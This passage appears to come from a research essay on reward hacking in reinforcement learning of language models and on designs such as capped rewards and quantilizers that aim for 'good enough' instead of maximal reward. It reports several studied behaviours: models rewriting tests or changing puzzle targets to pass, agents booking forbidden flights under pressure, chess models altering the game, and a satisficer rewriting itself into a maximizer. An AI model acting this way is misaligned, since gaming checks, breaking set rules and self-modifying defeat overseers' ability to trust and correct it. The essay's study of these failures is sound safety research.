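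Suppose the reward is pass or fail, and the share of answers that pass honestly has leveled off at 60%. If the training reward then rises to 80%, the other 20 percentage points must come from gaming. A training reward that stays at 80% is harder to interpret when the honest share is unknown. Every passing answer could be honest, or 50% of answers could pass honestly and 30% by gaming, with gaming replacing honest passes over time.

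GRPO encourages gaming most on questions where honest work fails, because when only one answer in a group passes, it gets a large advantage even if it passed by gaming. A satisficing agent that thinks of honest actions first behaves similarly, gaming only when honest work falls short of its aspiration level. Since GRPO produces a similar pattern without an aspiration level, gaming that starts after honest work fails is weak evidence that a model is satisficing.

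### The overoptimization curves of 2022

The best-known early measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), whose *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studied training on the scores of a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then trained policies on the smaller models' scores and measured true performance with the large model.

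The training reward kept rising, while true performance rose, leveled off and then fell. It followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The formula returns to zero, the performance of the untrained policy, at about 2.7 times that distance.

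Without a penalty on KL divergence, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the formula holds that far, a run 2.7 times the optimal length ends with no net gain.

In these experiments, true performance leveled off at a peak and then fell with further training. A policy that stopped at the peak would have done well, but the training reward didn't show where the peak was. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Using more comparisons improved final performance and reduced overoptimization.

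Later researchers found similar curves in other training methods, and ways to delay the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the process four times, collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest answers in each round. Overoptimization shrank each round, but a little remained after the fourth.

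In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counseling and creative writing. When they trained on the reward model alone, its score kept rising, but results on outside tests eventually fell. They then had a language model read the policy's answers during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favor. This allowed longer training and led to better results.

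As Baldo and colleagues note, developers have also moved from reward models to rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers can train models on these rewards for much longer, but a model that can edit the tests may earn the reward without writing good code.

### A number puzzle with a way to cheat

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that measures this kind of cheating exactly. The model must combine several numbers, using each once, to reach a target. One file contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another contains the test. The model returns both files, so it can either solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the numbers or the target, or by rewriting the test so that any answer passes.

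The training reward depended on the test, with a small bonus for correct formatting. Khalifa and colleagues separately checked each answer against the original puzzle, which gave them the true reward. They counted an answer as cheating if it passed the test but failed this check.

Eight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained using GRPO. Six got better at the puzzles without learning to cheat. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, started cheating at about the time their true reward leveled off.

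Khalifa and colleagues then added a stage before reinforcement learning in which the models imitated about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. That model had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and about 1.2% of the solutions contained cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had been honest before, reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%. Their cheating began as their true reward fell, so they were giving up a skill they already had. Llama-3.1-8B imitated the same solutions and still hardly ever cheated.

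The first pattern could be a search that restarts when honest progress falls short, or the cheating may itself have caused the plateau. An answer that cheats doesn't solve the puzzle, so true reward has less room to grow once cheating spreads. The two changes happened at about the same time, so the curves don't show which came first.

The second pattern is harder to reconcile with satisficing, because an agent who is content with the pay from honest work has no reason to abandon it. Under GRPO, the policy can still move away from honest work as long as some honest attempts fail, because a successful cheat then scores above the group average.

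In one example, the task was to combine the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 to make 57, which can be done with 83 − 96/6 − 10. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct tried three combinations, which gave 29, 163 and 175, and then changed the target to 175. Simon's agent also lowers its target when a search fails, but it then gets a lower payoff, whereas the model got full reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the test accept any answer.

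Early training seems to matter here much as search order matters for a satisficing agent. In another experiment, three small models imitated 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating. All three started cheating sooner when the share was higher. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheating example from the o4-mini solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never cheated during reinforcement learning. It also solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried.

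The cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems. On the HumanEval benchmark, 41% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's passing answers cheated after reinforcement learning on the puzzles, up from 4% in the original model. The rate rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after imitation and 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from LeetCode, a site for practicing programming, the three trained models' rates were 10%, 14% and 10%.

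These figures are less exact than those for the puzzles, because another language model judged which answers involved cheating. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers. The models also cheated differently on HumanEval, typically writing the expected outputs into their programs instead of disabling the test, so they had learned something more general than one trick.

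### Making honest success scarcer

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, changed how often honest work earned reward, so their study better tests whether a shortfall causes gaming. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode problems and let them rewrite the tests. A program received a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test.

In this study, the models often cheated during the first ten or so training steps by rewriting the tests, but their programs failed the new tests too. For the next fifteen steps they mostly attempted real solutions, with little success. Then they went back to cheating, this time by replacing the tests with statements that always passed. The same sequence appeared in all five runs of each model.

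Wu and Tang tested whether the lack of honest reward caused the return to cheating by giving the models easier problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving these honestly and never returned to cheating. Llama-3.2-3B still solved fewer problems and did return to cheating. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step. Both models returned to cheating sooner as the limit was lowered from 50 to 10.

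This is good evidence that scarce honest success leads to gaming under GRPO, as one would expect if the model were a satisficing agent below its aspiration level. But the limit also changed how strongly training reinforced honest work relative to cheating, which affects a reward-maximizing process too. To isolate an aspiration level, Wu and Tang would have had to lower the rewards for honest work and cheating equally. Subtracting a constant from every reward has no effect under GRPO, so this would not have moved these models toward cheating during training.

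### Do training and held-out reward level off together?

If developers can't check for cheating directly, they can compare the training reward with the reward on questions they kept out of training. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, turned this comparison into a formal test. They model GRPO training as a damped spring that settles at its resting position, which gives the curve

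R(t) = R∞ − (R∞ − R₀)(1 + ωt)e^(−ωt).

The reward starts at R₀ and approaches a plateau at R∞ at a speed set by ω. It rises slowly at first and fastest at t = 1/ω, when it is about 26% of the way up. It then slows, and is about 95% of the way up at t = 4.7/ω.

Ghosh and colleagues trained three models on grade-school math problems, using groups of 4 and 16 answers for each model. The curve explained at least 91% of the variation in training reward in all six cases.

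The test expresses the training reward and the held-out reward each as a fraction of its own total rise. In a healthy run, the two fractions stay equal. If the training reward is 80% of the way to its plateau when the held-out reward is only 50% of the way, the policy may be learning something that increases reward only in training. The test also compares how fast the two rewards approach their plateaus.

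Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat failed both versions of the test with groups of 4. Larger groups brought the two rewards closer together. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had the healthiest run, with groups of 16. Its two rewards approached their plateaus at about the same rate for most of training.

Ghosh and colleagues interpret the failures as a sign of reward hacking, but they infer this from the curves and don't report any examples of cheating. The scoring program compared each final answer with the correct one, which leaves little to exploit. A model that learned the training problems faster than the general skill would also fail the test. The test also depends on fitting a curve to the held-out reward, which they measured only every 100 steps. With groups of 4, that fit was poor for both models that failed.

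Another limitation is that the comparison of speeds divides by how fast the training reward approaches its plateau, so it is undefined once the reward stops changing. It can detect a gap on the way to the plateau, but it can't show whether gaming rises or falls afterward.

### Explanations that shrink

A reward can also level off while the model's answers keep changing in ways the reward doesn't measure. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models at Meta to decide whether content broke the company's rules and to explain their reasoning. When the reward depended on the final decision, it soon stopped rising, while the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50.

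Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. Whether it counts as gaming depends on what Meta wanted. If Meta wanted only correct decisions, a shorter explanation that leads to the same decision just takes less compute. If it also wanted sound reasons, the models' explanations fell short on part of the job that the reward didn't measure, though shortening them didn't in itself raise the score.

A person paid only for decisions might stop writing explanations to save effort. Why a policy would stop is less clear, since it doesn't get tired and the reward doesn't penalize length. Long explanations may have led to wrong decisions slightly more often, or the training method may have favored short answers. Liu and colleagues did adjust the method to reduce a length-related bias. Neither cause requires a threshold at which the policy is satisfied.

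The short explanations did distort the rate of factual errors, which fell during training largely because the models made fewer statements that could be wrong.

The models could also improve beyond the plateau. Liu and colleagues added rewards for good reasoning and for explanations of a suitable length. On one task, this raised F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed violations and false alarms, from 0.49 to 0.61 for one model and from 0.47 to 0.60 for another. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the gains are not precise. The score for decisions leveled off early, but the score for reasoning kept rising for most of training. Training beyond the plateau was useful here because another part of the reward still differed between better and worse answers.

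### Settling on the wrong strategy

A policy can also reach its plateau by gaming and then stay there. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studies this in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves between squares. Each game gives the agent a reward and has a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted.

In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to drive laps around a track and earns a reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. It can also earn this reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and all four learned to step back and forth. For the two largest, the reward leveled off at about 22, while the hidden score ended near 0.

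Çağatan and Zhao report that the models never tried driving whole laps in training, so GRPO had nothing better to reinforce, even though the result looks like an agent who finds one rewarding action and stops searching. Driving laps might not have raised the reward much anyway. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a larger model they tested without further training, did drive laps and received a reward of only 24, although its hidden score was 48. An agent who wanted a reward of 20 would have been satisfied with either strategy, and one who maximized reward would have gained little by switching.

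In another game, Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut lowers the reward only when a supervisor is present, but it always lowers the hidden score. The untrained models scored badly on both. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model had a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Çağatan and Zhao tried to encourage exploration with different prompts, a longer memory of past moves and a bonus for varied outputs. None of these stopped the models from settling on the shortcut, though one prompt delayed it.

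Training could work well when the reward matched the designer's goal. In Distributional Shift, where the layout changes between training and testing, performance in the changed layout improved as reward steadily rose.

Models can also use such shortcuts without any training on these games. GPT-5-mini, for example, got stuck stepping back and forth in Boat Race. But the prompts described neither the goal nor the rewards, so the model may not have understood what the designer wanted. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still less than half the score Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without being told the goal.

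### Finished models under pressure

The closest parallel to people who cheat after falling short comes from trained models with fixed weights. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), Jiang and Tang gave such models tasks in which following the rules made success difficult or impossible. In one task, the model had to get a traveler to Tokyo by 9:00 without flying. It searched for trains and found the fastest would arrive five hours late. It then booked a flight, saying the urgency justified an exception.

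Across the tasks, GPT-4o followed 71% of the applicable rules under low pressure and 55% under high pressure. Its success rate rose from 61% to 69%, partly because the measure counted tasks as successful even if the model broke rules to complete them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule-following fell further, from 69% to 47%, but its success rate also fell. Asking GPT-4o to check its own plans for violations didn't help.

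Jiang and Tang distinguish this behavior from reward hacking because the rules and the goal were clear. The models weren't exploiting a mistake in a reward. In this respect they were more like the firms that paid bribes or skipped safety measures when profits were low than the firms that falsified their accounts.

The Tokyo example follows Simon's procedure quite closely. The model examined permitted options first, found none that was good enough, and only then considered a forbidden one. When the prompt didn't stress urgency, the model met the same obstacle but said no permitted route was available and refused to break the rule. A satisficing agent might likewise lower its aspiration level instead of cheating.

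But a maximizing agent could behave the same way. If arriving late is worth 0, arriving on time is worth 5 and breaking the rule subtracts 3, the agent takes a train whenever one arrives on time and otherwise books a flight. Without the urgency, arriving on time might be worth only 2, and the agent would refuse to break the rule. To tell the two explanations apart, Jiang and Tang would have needed to offer a rule-breaking option that was much better than a satisfactory permitted one. A satisficing agent that considered the permitted option first would ignore the better one.

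*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models playing chess altered the game when ordinary play looked likely to lose. This shows that falling behind can prompt a model to cheat, but it doesn't show how the model decides, because neither a player satisfied with winning nor one maximizing its chance of winning has a reason to cheat when it can win honestly.

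The experiments with people could sometimes measure how much a person cheated. Students with a goal of nine words lied mostly when they had made eight, and many who fell further short admitted it. The number puzzles and programming tasks offer no comparable evidence, because a model that almost passes a test gets the same credit as one that fails completely. A task that gave partial credit and allowed lies of different sizes would show whether models also cheat only as much as they need to.

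## Can a reward be designed so that a model stops at good enough?

The training of those models did not define any reward as high enough. Engineers can try to change that in two ways. They can keep a learner that maximizes reward but flatten the reward, so that scores above some level add little or no reward. Or they can replace maximizing with a rule that accepts any result in a given range.

### Flattening the reward

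The simplest way to flatten a reward is to cap it. If a reward model scores an answer r, the training program can use min(r, 5) as the reward, so that scores of 6 and 60 count the same. Like the courier whose commission stops at $160, the policy still maximizes its reward but gains nothing by scoring above the cap.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared reward caps with smoother curves by training Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). When trained on raw scores, the model earned higher and higher scores while its answers got worse, as in the overoptimization curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Lowering the cap reduced the score but improved the answers.

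The curve that worked best is a sigmoid, which Fu and colleagues call Preference as Reward:

reward = 1/(1 + e^−(r − r_ref)).

Here r_ref is the score of an answer from the model before reinforcement learning. An answer that scores the same as this reference gets a reward of 0.50, and one that scores a point higher gets 0.73. Going from 5 points above the reference to 6 adds only 0.004. The reward equals the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference.

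After each policy had trained for one pass through the data, another language model compared its answers with the starting model's, with a correction for length. The policy trained on the sigmoid had a win rate of 70.8%, while the policy trained on raw scores had a win rate of 0.1% and its answers had more than doubled in length.

Limiting the reward was not enough alone. One method clipped scores to within one standard deviation of their running average, and its policy won none of the comparisons. This is probably because the ceiling rises with the policy's own results, as an adaptive aspiration does, so the policy never reaches a final level. Another reward curve gave almost nothing until an answer scored about 3 points above the reference, then rose steeply to its maximum. The policy trained on it learned slowly at first and later gamed the reward. Of the curves tested, this one is the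 closest to a threshold, and the starting model's answers scored far below that threshold.

The sigmoid makes the training reward level off by design. Fu and colleagues found that answers were still good when this plateau began, so engineers could use it as a signal to stop training. The plateaus discussed earlier did not reliably indicate that answers were still good.

The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that the sigmoid works largely by keeping the critic stable. The way GRPO calculates advantages may also contribute. When one answer in a group beats seven equal ones, its advantage doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so shrinking the gap with a sigmoid makes no difference. Learning would stop only if a cap made all eight rewards exactly equal.

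### When a cap prevents gaming

A cap doesn't distinguish honest answers from gamed ones, so something else has to decide between them. In training with a KL penalty of weight β, it is the starting model. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(reward/β),

so two answers with the same reward keep the odds they started with.

Suppose the four actions in the effort example are a model's possible answers, with their payoffs of 0.6, 1.8, 1.2 and 5.6 as rewards. The model starts out shirking 20% of the time, working 60%, working hard 15% and gaming 5%. The formula then gives these shares of gaming after training:

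| Penalty weight β | No cap | Cap of 2 | Cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 8% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 82% | 6% |

Capping the reward at 1 keeps gaming close to its starting rate even if the penalty is weak, because honest work also earns the full reward. If the cap is 2, honest work falls just short of it and gaming earns slightly more. Under a weak penalty, this small difference almost entirely determines whether the model works or games. Like a satisficing agent's aspiration level, the cap has to be achievable through honest work.

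*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that a reshaped reward still fails under very aggressive optimization. It recommends combining reshaping with limits on how far the policy moves, but notes that weaker optimization doesn't fix an unreliable reward.

### Aiming for the peak

Engineers could also set the limit where true quality peaks. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) do this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* for rewards that combine several reward models, each scoring one aspect of an answer, such as relevance or politeness. Each model has a point θ beyond which a higher score no longer means a better answer.

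Their method, constrained PPO, keeps the policy as close as it can to the starting model while bringing each average score to its θ and no further. The policy maximizes

μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂ + … − KL penalty,

where the r's are the scores and the μ's are weights that change during training. A weight rises while its average score is below θ and falls once the score is above it. (Mathematicians call such weights Lagrange multipliers.) So if the answers are already relevant enough but not polite enough, training shifts its effort to politeness. Each reward model stayed in the range where it was useful, and the policies did better in evaluations.

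Finding θ is the hard part, because the reward model's score doesn't show where quality peaks. Moskovitz and colleagues describe a way to search for these points during a single training run, but any such search needs a separate measure of quality. If developers had a reliable measure that was easy to compute, they could train on it instead.

The target also applies to the average score. Suppose the target θ is 5. A policy whose answers all score 5 meets it, but so does one whose answers score 0 half the time and 10 the other half. The answers that score 10 may be the gamed ones.

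Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, object that limits of this kind keep a policy needlessly close to the starting model. They attribute the problem to unfamiliar answers rather than to high scores as such. In their test, a reward model and a stronger one agreed on which of two answers was better about 76% of the time when the policy's answer resembled the reward model's training data throughout, but only 58% when it contained word choices that the data didn't support. Their method gives unsupported word choices the lowest possible value and leaves other values unchanged. The policy is then still optimized for high scores, but only among answers that the reward model can judge.

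### A separate threshold for each prompt

A single cap can be so low that every answer to an easy prompt reaches it, or so high that no answer to a hard prompt does. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, instead calculate a threshold for each prompt. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, which has the same order of moves as a contract. The designer commits to a reward between 0 and B for every possible answer, and the model then responds with the policy with the highest reward after the KL penalty.

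Wang and colleagues prove that the designer should pay the full B for every answer worth more to the user than some threshold m, and nothing for every answer worth less. The threshold has to satisfy

m = the average value of the answers that the resulting policy gives.

Making an answer more likely raises the average reward if that answer's reward is above average and lowers it if that reward is below average. The aspiration level in Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray's model of the Prisoner's Dilemma had to meet a similar condition.

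In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If β is 1 and the designer uses these values as rewards, the share of neutral answers rises to only 23%. With rewards of 0 for the slanted answer and 3 for the neutral one, it rises to 69%. The average value to the user is then 1.69, which is also the threshold.

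This threshold rises with the strength of the reward, so a stronger reward brings the designer closer to demanding the best answer. Suppose four answers are equally likely at the start and worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the reward can at most double an answer's odds relative to an unrewarded one, the threshold is 1.83, and the answers worth 2 and 3 both get the full reward. If it can quadruple the odds, the threshold is 2.14, and only the answer worth 3 gets any reward.

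Capping the reward at B limits gaming. No answer can become more than e^(B/β) times as likely as it was in the starting model, because the reward multiplies its weight by at most that factor and never lowers the weight of any other answer. Wang and colleagues prove a related limit on the KL divergence. But if the measure of value can itself be gamed, a gamed answer that scores above the threshold gets the full B.

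They tested the idea on models with fixed weights, using the reward to steer each word choice as the model wrote. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-8B on one set of prompts, with two steering methods.

| Reward used for steering | Reward-guided search | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Raw score | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Capped score | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Threshold for each prompt | 3.40 | 3.37 |

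Wang and colleagues report that capping the reward reduced reward hacking but also gave excellent and acceptable answers the same reward. This eliminated nearly all the benefit of steering with controlled decoding but did no harm with reward-guided search.

A strict threshold also erases these differences, and a tiny change in value can flip the reward from 0 to B. Wang and colleagues therefore used a smoothed version in their tests, B/(1 + e^(−α(value − m))), where α sets how sharp the step is. This function has the same shape as Fu and colleagues' sigmoid but a different center.

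The scores in the table come from the same reward model that steered the answers, so they can't rule out gaming. As a check, GPT-4 compared answers from the threshold method with answers steered by raw scores, and rated the threshold answers at least as good about 67% of the time. That figure includes ties, so it overstates how often the threshold answers were better.

### Aiming for a range

All these learners still maximize something. Dima and colleagues instead change the decision rule, so that their agents try to keep expected totals within an acceptable range. Their program uses a model of the agent's surroundings to calculate which expected totals remain possible after each action.

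Suppose the user wants an expected total of 6. The agent first picks any action as a candidate, and this one can lead only to totals between 8 and 12. To bring the expected total down to 6, the agent needs a second candidate with lower totals, for example between 0 and 5. It takes the first action with probability 1/3 and then aims for 8, or takes the second with probability 2/3 and then aims for 5. The expected total is (8 + 2 × 5)/3 = 6. At the next step, the agent repeats the procedure with its new aim, minus whatever it has already received.

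The program gives the freely chosen action the highest probability it can. The agent can use this freedom to act more safely. It can choose at random, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way, or stay close to what people usually do. It can also avoid situations in which a malfunction would let it disorder its surroundings. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing any of these criteria, because that could bring back the problem they want to avoid.

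If the user's aim is achievable, the agent is guaranteed to fulfill it in expectation. An agent that starts with only a minimum total can later acquire a maximum, because the program may narrow the range at each step. But the guarantee requires a correct model with a finite number of situations, none of which the agent can return to. Dima and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn the necessary quantities from experience, and report encouraging preliminary results for tasks with a single total.

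### When the level is out of reach

Risk-sensitive satisficing is a rule for learning by trial and error without such a model. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyze how it works. The learner always takes the option with the highest value of

(share of past trials) × (average reward − S),

where S is the aspiration level. The numbers in this example are made up:

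| Option | Trials | Average reward | Value if S = 0.6 | Value if S = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0.70 | 0.070 | −0.140 |
| B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.042 | −0.042 |
| C | 2 | 0.50 | −0.002 | −0.008 |

With an aspiration level of 0.6, the learner sticks with A, which is familiar and satisfactory, although B has done slightly better. With a level of 0.9, no option is satisfactory, so the learner turns to C, which it has hardly tried. Shinriki and colleagues show that the learner in effect treats an untried option as just reaching the aspiration level, and that this changes only as trials accumulate.

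If S lies between the true averages of the best and second-best options, only the best one is satisfactory. An earlier proof shows that the learner's total loss from choosing worse options then stays finite. But satisficing at this level amounts to maximizing, and a designer would already need to know roughly how good the best option is to set S there.

Shinriki and colleagues also set S to 1.0 in simulations with eight options that either succeeded or failed. No option succeeded every time, so exploration never settled and losses grew in proportion to the number of trials.

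They then let the learner lower its level as evidence came in. For example, suppose the best option so far has succeeded 80% of the time and its only rival 50%. The adjusted level is about 0.91 after 6 trials of the rival and 0.80 after 20, by which time the rival is unlikely to be better. This reduced the losses, but no one has yet proved that it will do so in general.

None of these simulations included gaming the reward. If option C were a way of gaming it that succeeded 95% of the time, a learner with an aspiration level of 0.9 would settle on C, like the dissatisfied agent described earlier. Lowering the level might prevent this, but only if the level dropped before the learner had tried C often enough to be satisfied with it.

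### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, as described earlier, picks at random from the top share q of a trusted distribution of actions. The limit on the harm it can do follows in a few steps:

1. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution.
2. The actions in the top share have a total probability of q. To choose among them in their original proportions, the quantilizer takes each with probability γ(a)/q and takes all other actions with probability 0.
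3. So it never takes any action with a probability above γ(a)/q.
4. Let c(a) be the harm from action a, which is zero or more. The quantilizer's expected harm is at most the sum of c(a) × γ(a)/q over all actions, which is 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted distribution.

To apply this to gaming, let c be 1 for every action that games the reward and 0 for the rest. If 1% of trusted actions game the reward and q is 0.1, the quantilizer games it at most 10% of the time. The rate reaches 10% if all the gaming actions score in the top tenth.

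Khalifa and colleagues trained models to imitate number-puzzle solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated. If a model cheated at exactly that rate, a quantilizer based on it with q = 0.1 would cheat at most 12% of the time. Two of their models cheated far more often than that after reinforcement learning.

The flattened rewards produce similar results. In the table of caps, a cap of 1 with a weak penalty gave 6% gaming, the same as quantilization with q = 0.8 in the earlier example.

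*Embedded Agency* warns that it is risky to let the designer set the strength of the selection, because increasing it (lowering q) seems to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden. If the 1% of actions that game the measure have the highest scores, the share of chosen actions that game it rises from 10% at q = 0.1 to 50% at q = 0.02 and 100% at q = 0.01. The measured score also rises throughout, so the designer cannot use it to detect the failure.

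The bound also depends on harm being rare in the trusted distribution. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect this when the distribution comes from a human teacher. A teacher may forget to penalize some failures, but shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make themselves.

Repeated choices weaken the bound. Suppose harm requires three particular choices in a row, each with a probability of 10% in the trusted distribution, so the full sequence has a probability of 0.1%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that treats each choice separately could make all three with certainty, a thousand times as often. MIRI lists repeated games among the weaknesses of ordinary quantilizers. A language model makes a choice at every word, so it would be safer to rank whole answers than single words. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions, under an assumption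 about how harms at different times are related, and shows that computing such a policy isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyzes a version with an explicit threshold. The agent picks at random among all situations whose observed reward is at least δ, though the observed reward is wrong in a few of them. Suppose 100 situations have an observed reward of at least 0.8, and at most 5 of these readings are wrong. Even if the true reward in those 5 is zero, the agent gets at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 on average. A maximizing agent might choose one of the 5. But if the threshold were so high that only 5 situations passed it, all 5 readings might be wrong.

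The designs differ in where the level comes from and in what happens above it:

| Design | Who sets the level? | Can honest work reach it? | What decides above it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap or sigmoid | Engineers, or the starting model's score | If it is low enough | The starting model's habits, plus small score differences with a sigmoid |
| Constrained PPO | A search for the peak in true quality | Yes, if the search finds the peak | Closeness to the starting model |
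| Threshold for each prompt | A formula based on the starting model's answers | Some answers always do, but they may be gamed | The starting model's habits |
| Range of expected totals | The user | The program checks only that some policy can | Chance or safety criteria |
| Risk-sensitive satisficing | The designer, sometimes adjusted by evidence | Not if it exceeds the best honest option | How often the learner has tried each option |
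| Quantilizer | The choice of q and the trusted distribution | If honest actions are common in the top share | Chance, weighted by the trusted distribution |

### Would a satisficing agent turn itself into a maximizing one?

An agent that can modify itself might not keep the rule its designers gave it. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong considers an agent that is satisfied once its expected utility reaches a certain level. The agent could look for a plan that reaches the level, or it could rewrite itself as a maximizing agent, which would then find a plan at least as good. If planning is hard and rewriting is easy, rewriting itself is the simpler way to reach the level, and the agent's rule gives it no reason to avoid doing so. Armstrong concludes that satisficing agents are likely to be as dangerous as maximizing ones unless their designers rule out every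 version of this move.

Readers replied that an agent whose expected utility is already high enough would be just as satisfied to stay as it is. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer is enough to meet the requirement, whereas staying the same might not be. The argument therefore shows that the agent would accept rewriting itself as a maximizer, but not that it would prefer to. An agent that follows Simon's procedure takes the first satisfactory action it finds, so it rewrites itself only if it thinks of doing so before it thinks of another satisfactory action.

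One reader, BruceyB, gave an example in which the rewrite is the only satisfactory action. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse and get 10. As a satisficer, she would take the 9, so her expected prize would be 8.5, which isn't enough. As a maximizer, she would hold out for 10, which raises her expected prize to 9. So she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

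Sally runs into trouble because she judges each choice separately. If she could commit to a complete plan before the toss, she would plan to refuse the 9 and would not need to rewrite herself. She would still act like a maximizer in this game, but when several plans were satisfactory, she could choose among them as before.

Another reply is that the objection depends on whether the limit applies to the expected number of paperclips or to the number counted in each outcome. Consider a one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips, which is worth 10 on average. An agent whose target is an *expected* number of at least 9 accepts this gamble. An agent that counts no more than 9 paperclips in any outcome values the gamble at almost nothing and prefers 9 for certain. This second agent has good reason not to turn itself into a maximizer of paperclips, because the maximizer would take the gamble.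 But it still maximizes a capped utility, and Armstrong points out that it might obsessively count its paperclips to be slightly surer it has enough.

A range with an upper limit gives the agent a stronger reason to stay as it is. If only totals between 8 and 11 are acceptable, an agent that maximized the total would exceed 11. Dima and colleagues' agents can have such limits, but only on expected totals.

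An agent could also build a maximizing agent instead of becoming one, and MIRI hopes that quantilization would make this rare. By the bound above, if trusted actions include building a maximizing agent one time in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most one time in a hundred. *Embedded Agency* raises the concern that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization in the agents it builds. The two positions are compatible, because the protection depends entirely on how rarely trusted actions include building a maximizing agent. The protection would be weak for a system that imitates machine-learning engineers, who routinely train reward-maximizing models.
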